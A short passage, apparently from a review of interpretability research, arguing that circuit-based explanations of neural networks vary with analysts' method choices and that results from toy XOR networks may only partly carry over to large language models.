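Few studies report such intervals. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) mentions work that treats an explanation as a statistical estimate and analyses how much it varies. Its own experiments vary seven choices an analyst must make, and it concludes that evidence based on circuits isn't robust to reasonable changes in these choices. It also reports that its circuits weren't functionally interchangeable, so the variation can't be explained as several descriptions of the same mechanism. A researcher who names a unit using one deletion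 method and one measure of the output should therefore repeat the test with other methods and measures.

The toy results carry over in part. In language models, different groups of units can produce the same change, and flexible maps can align the models with algorithms they don't use. Nobody has shown that the number of incompatible algorithms grows in large models as it did in the XOR networks, because listing all the circuits of a large model is infeasible. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not arise in large models, but argue that anyone who believes this has to show why it would disappear.
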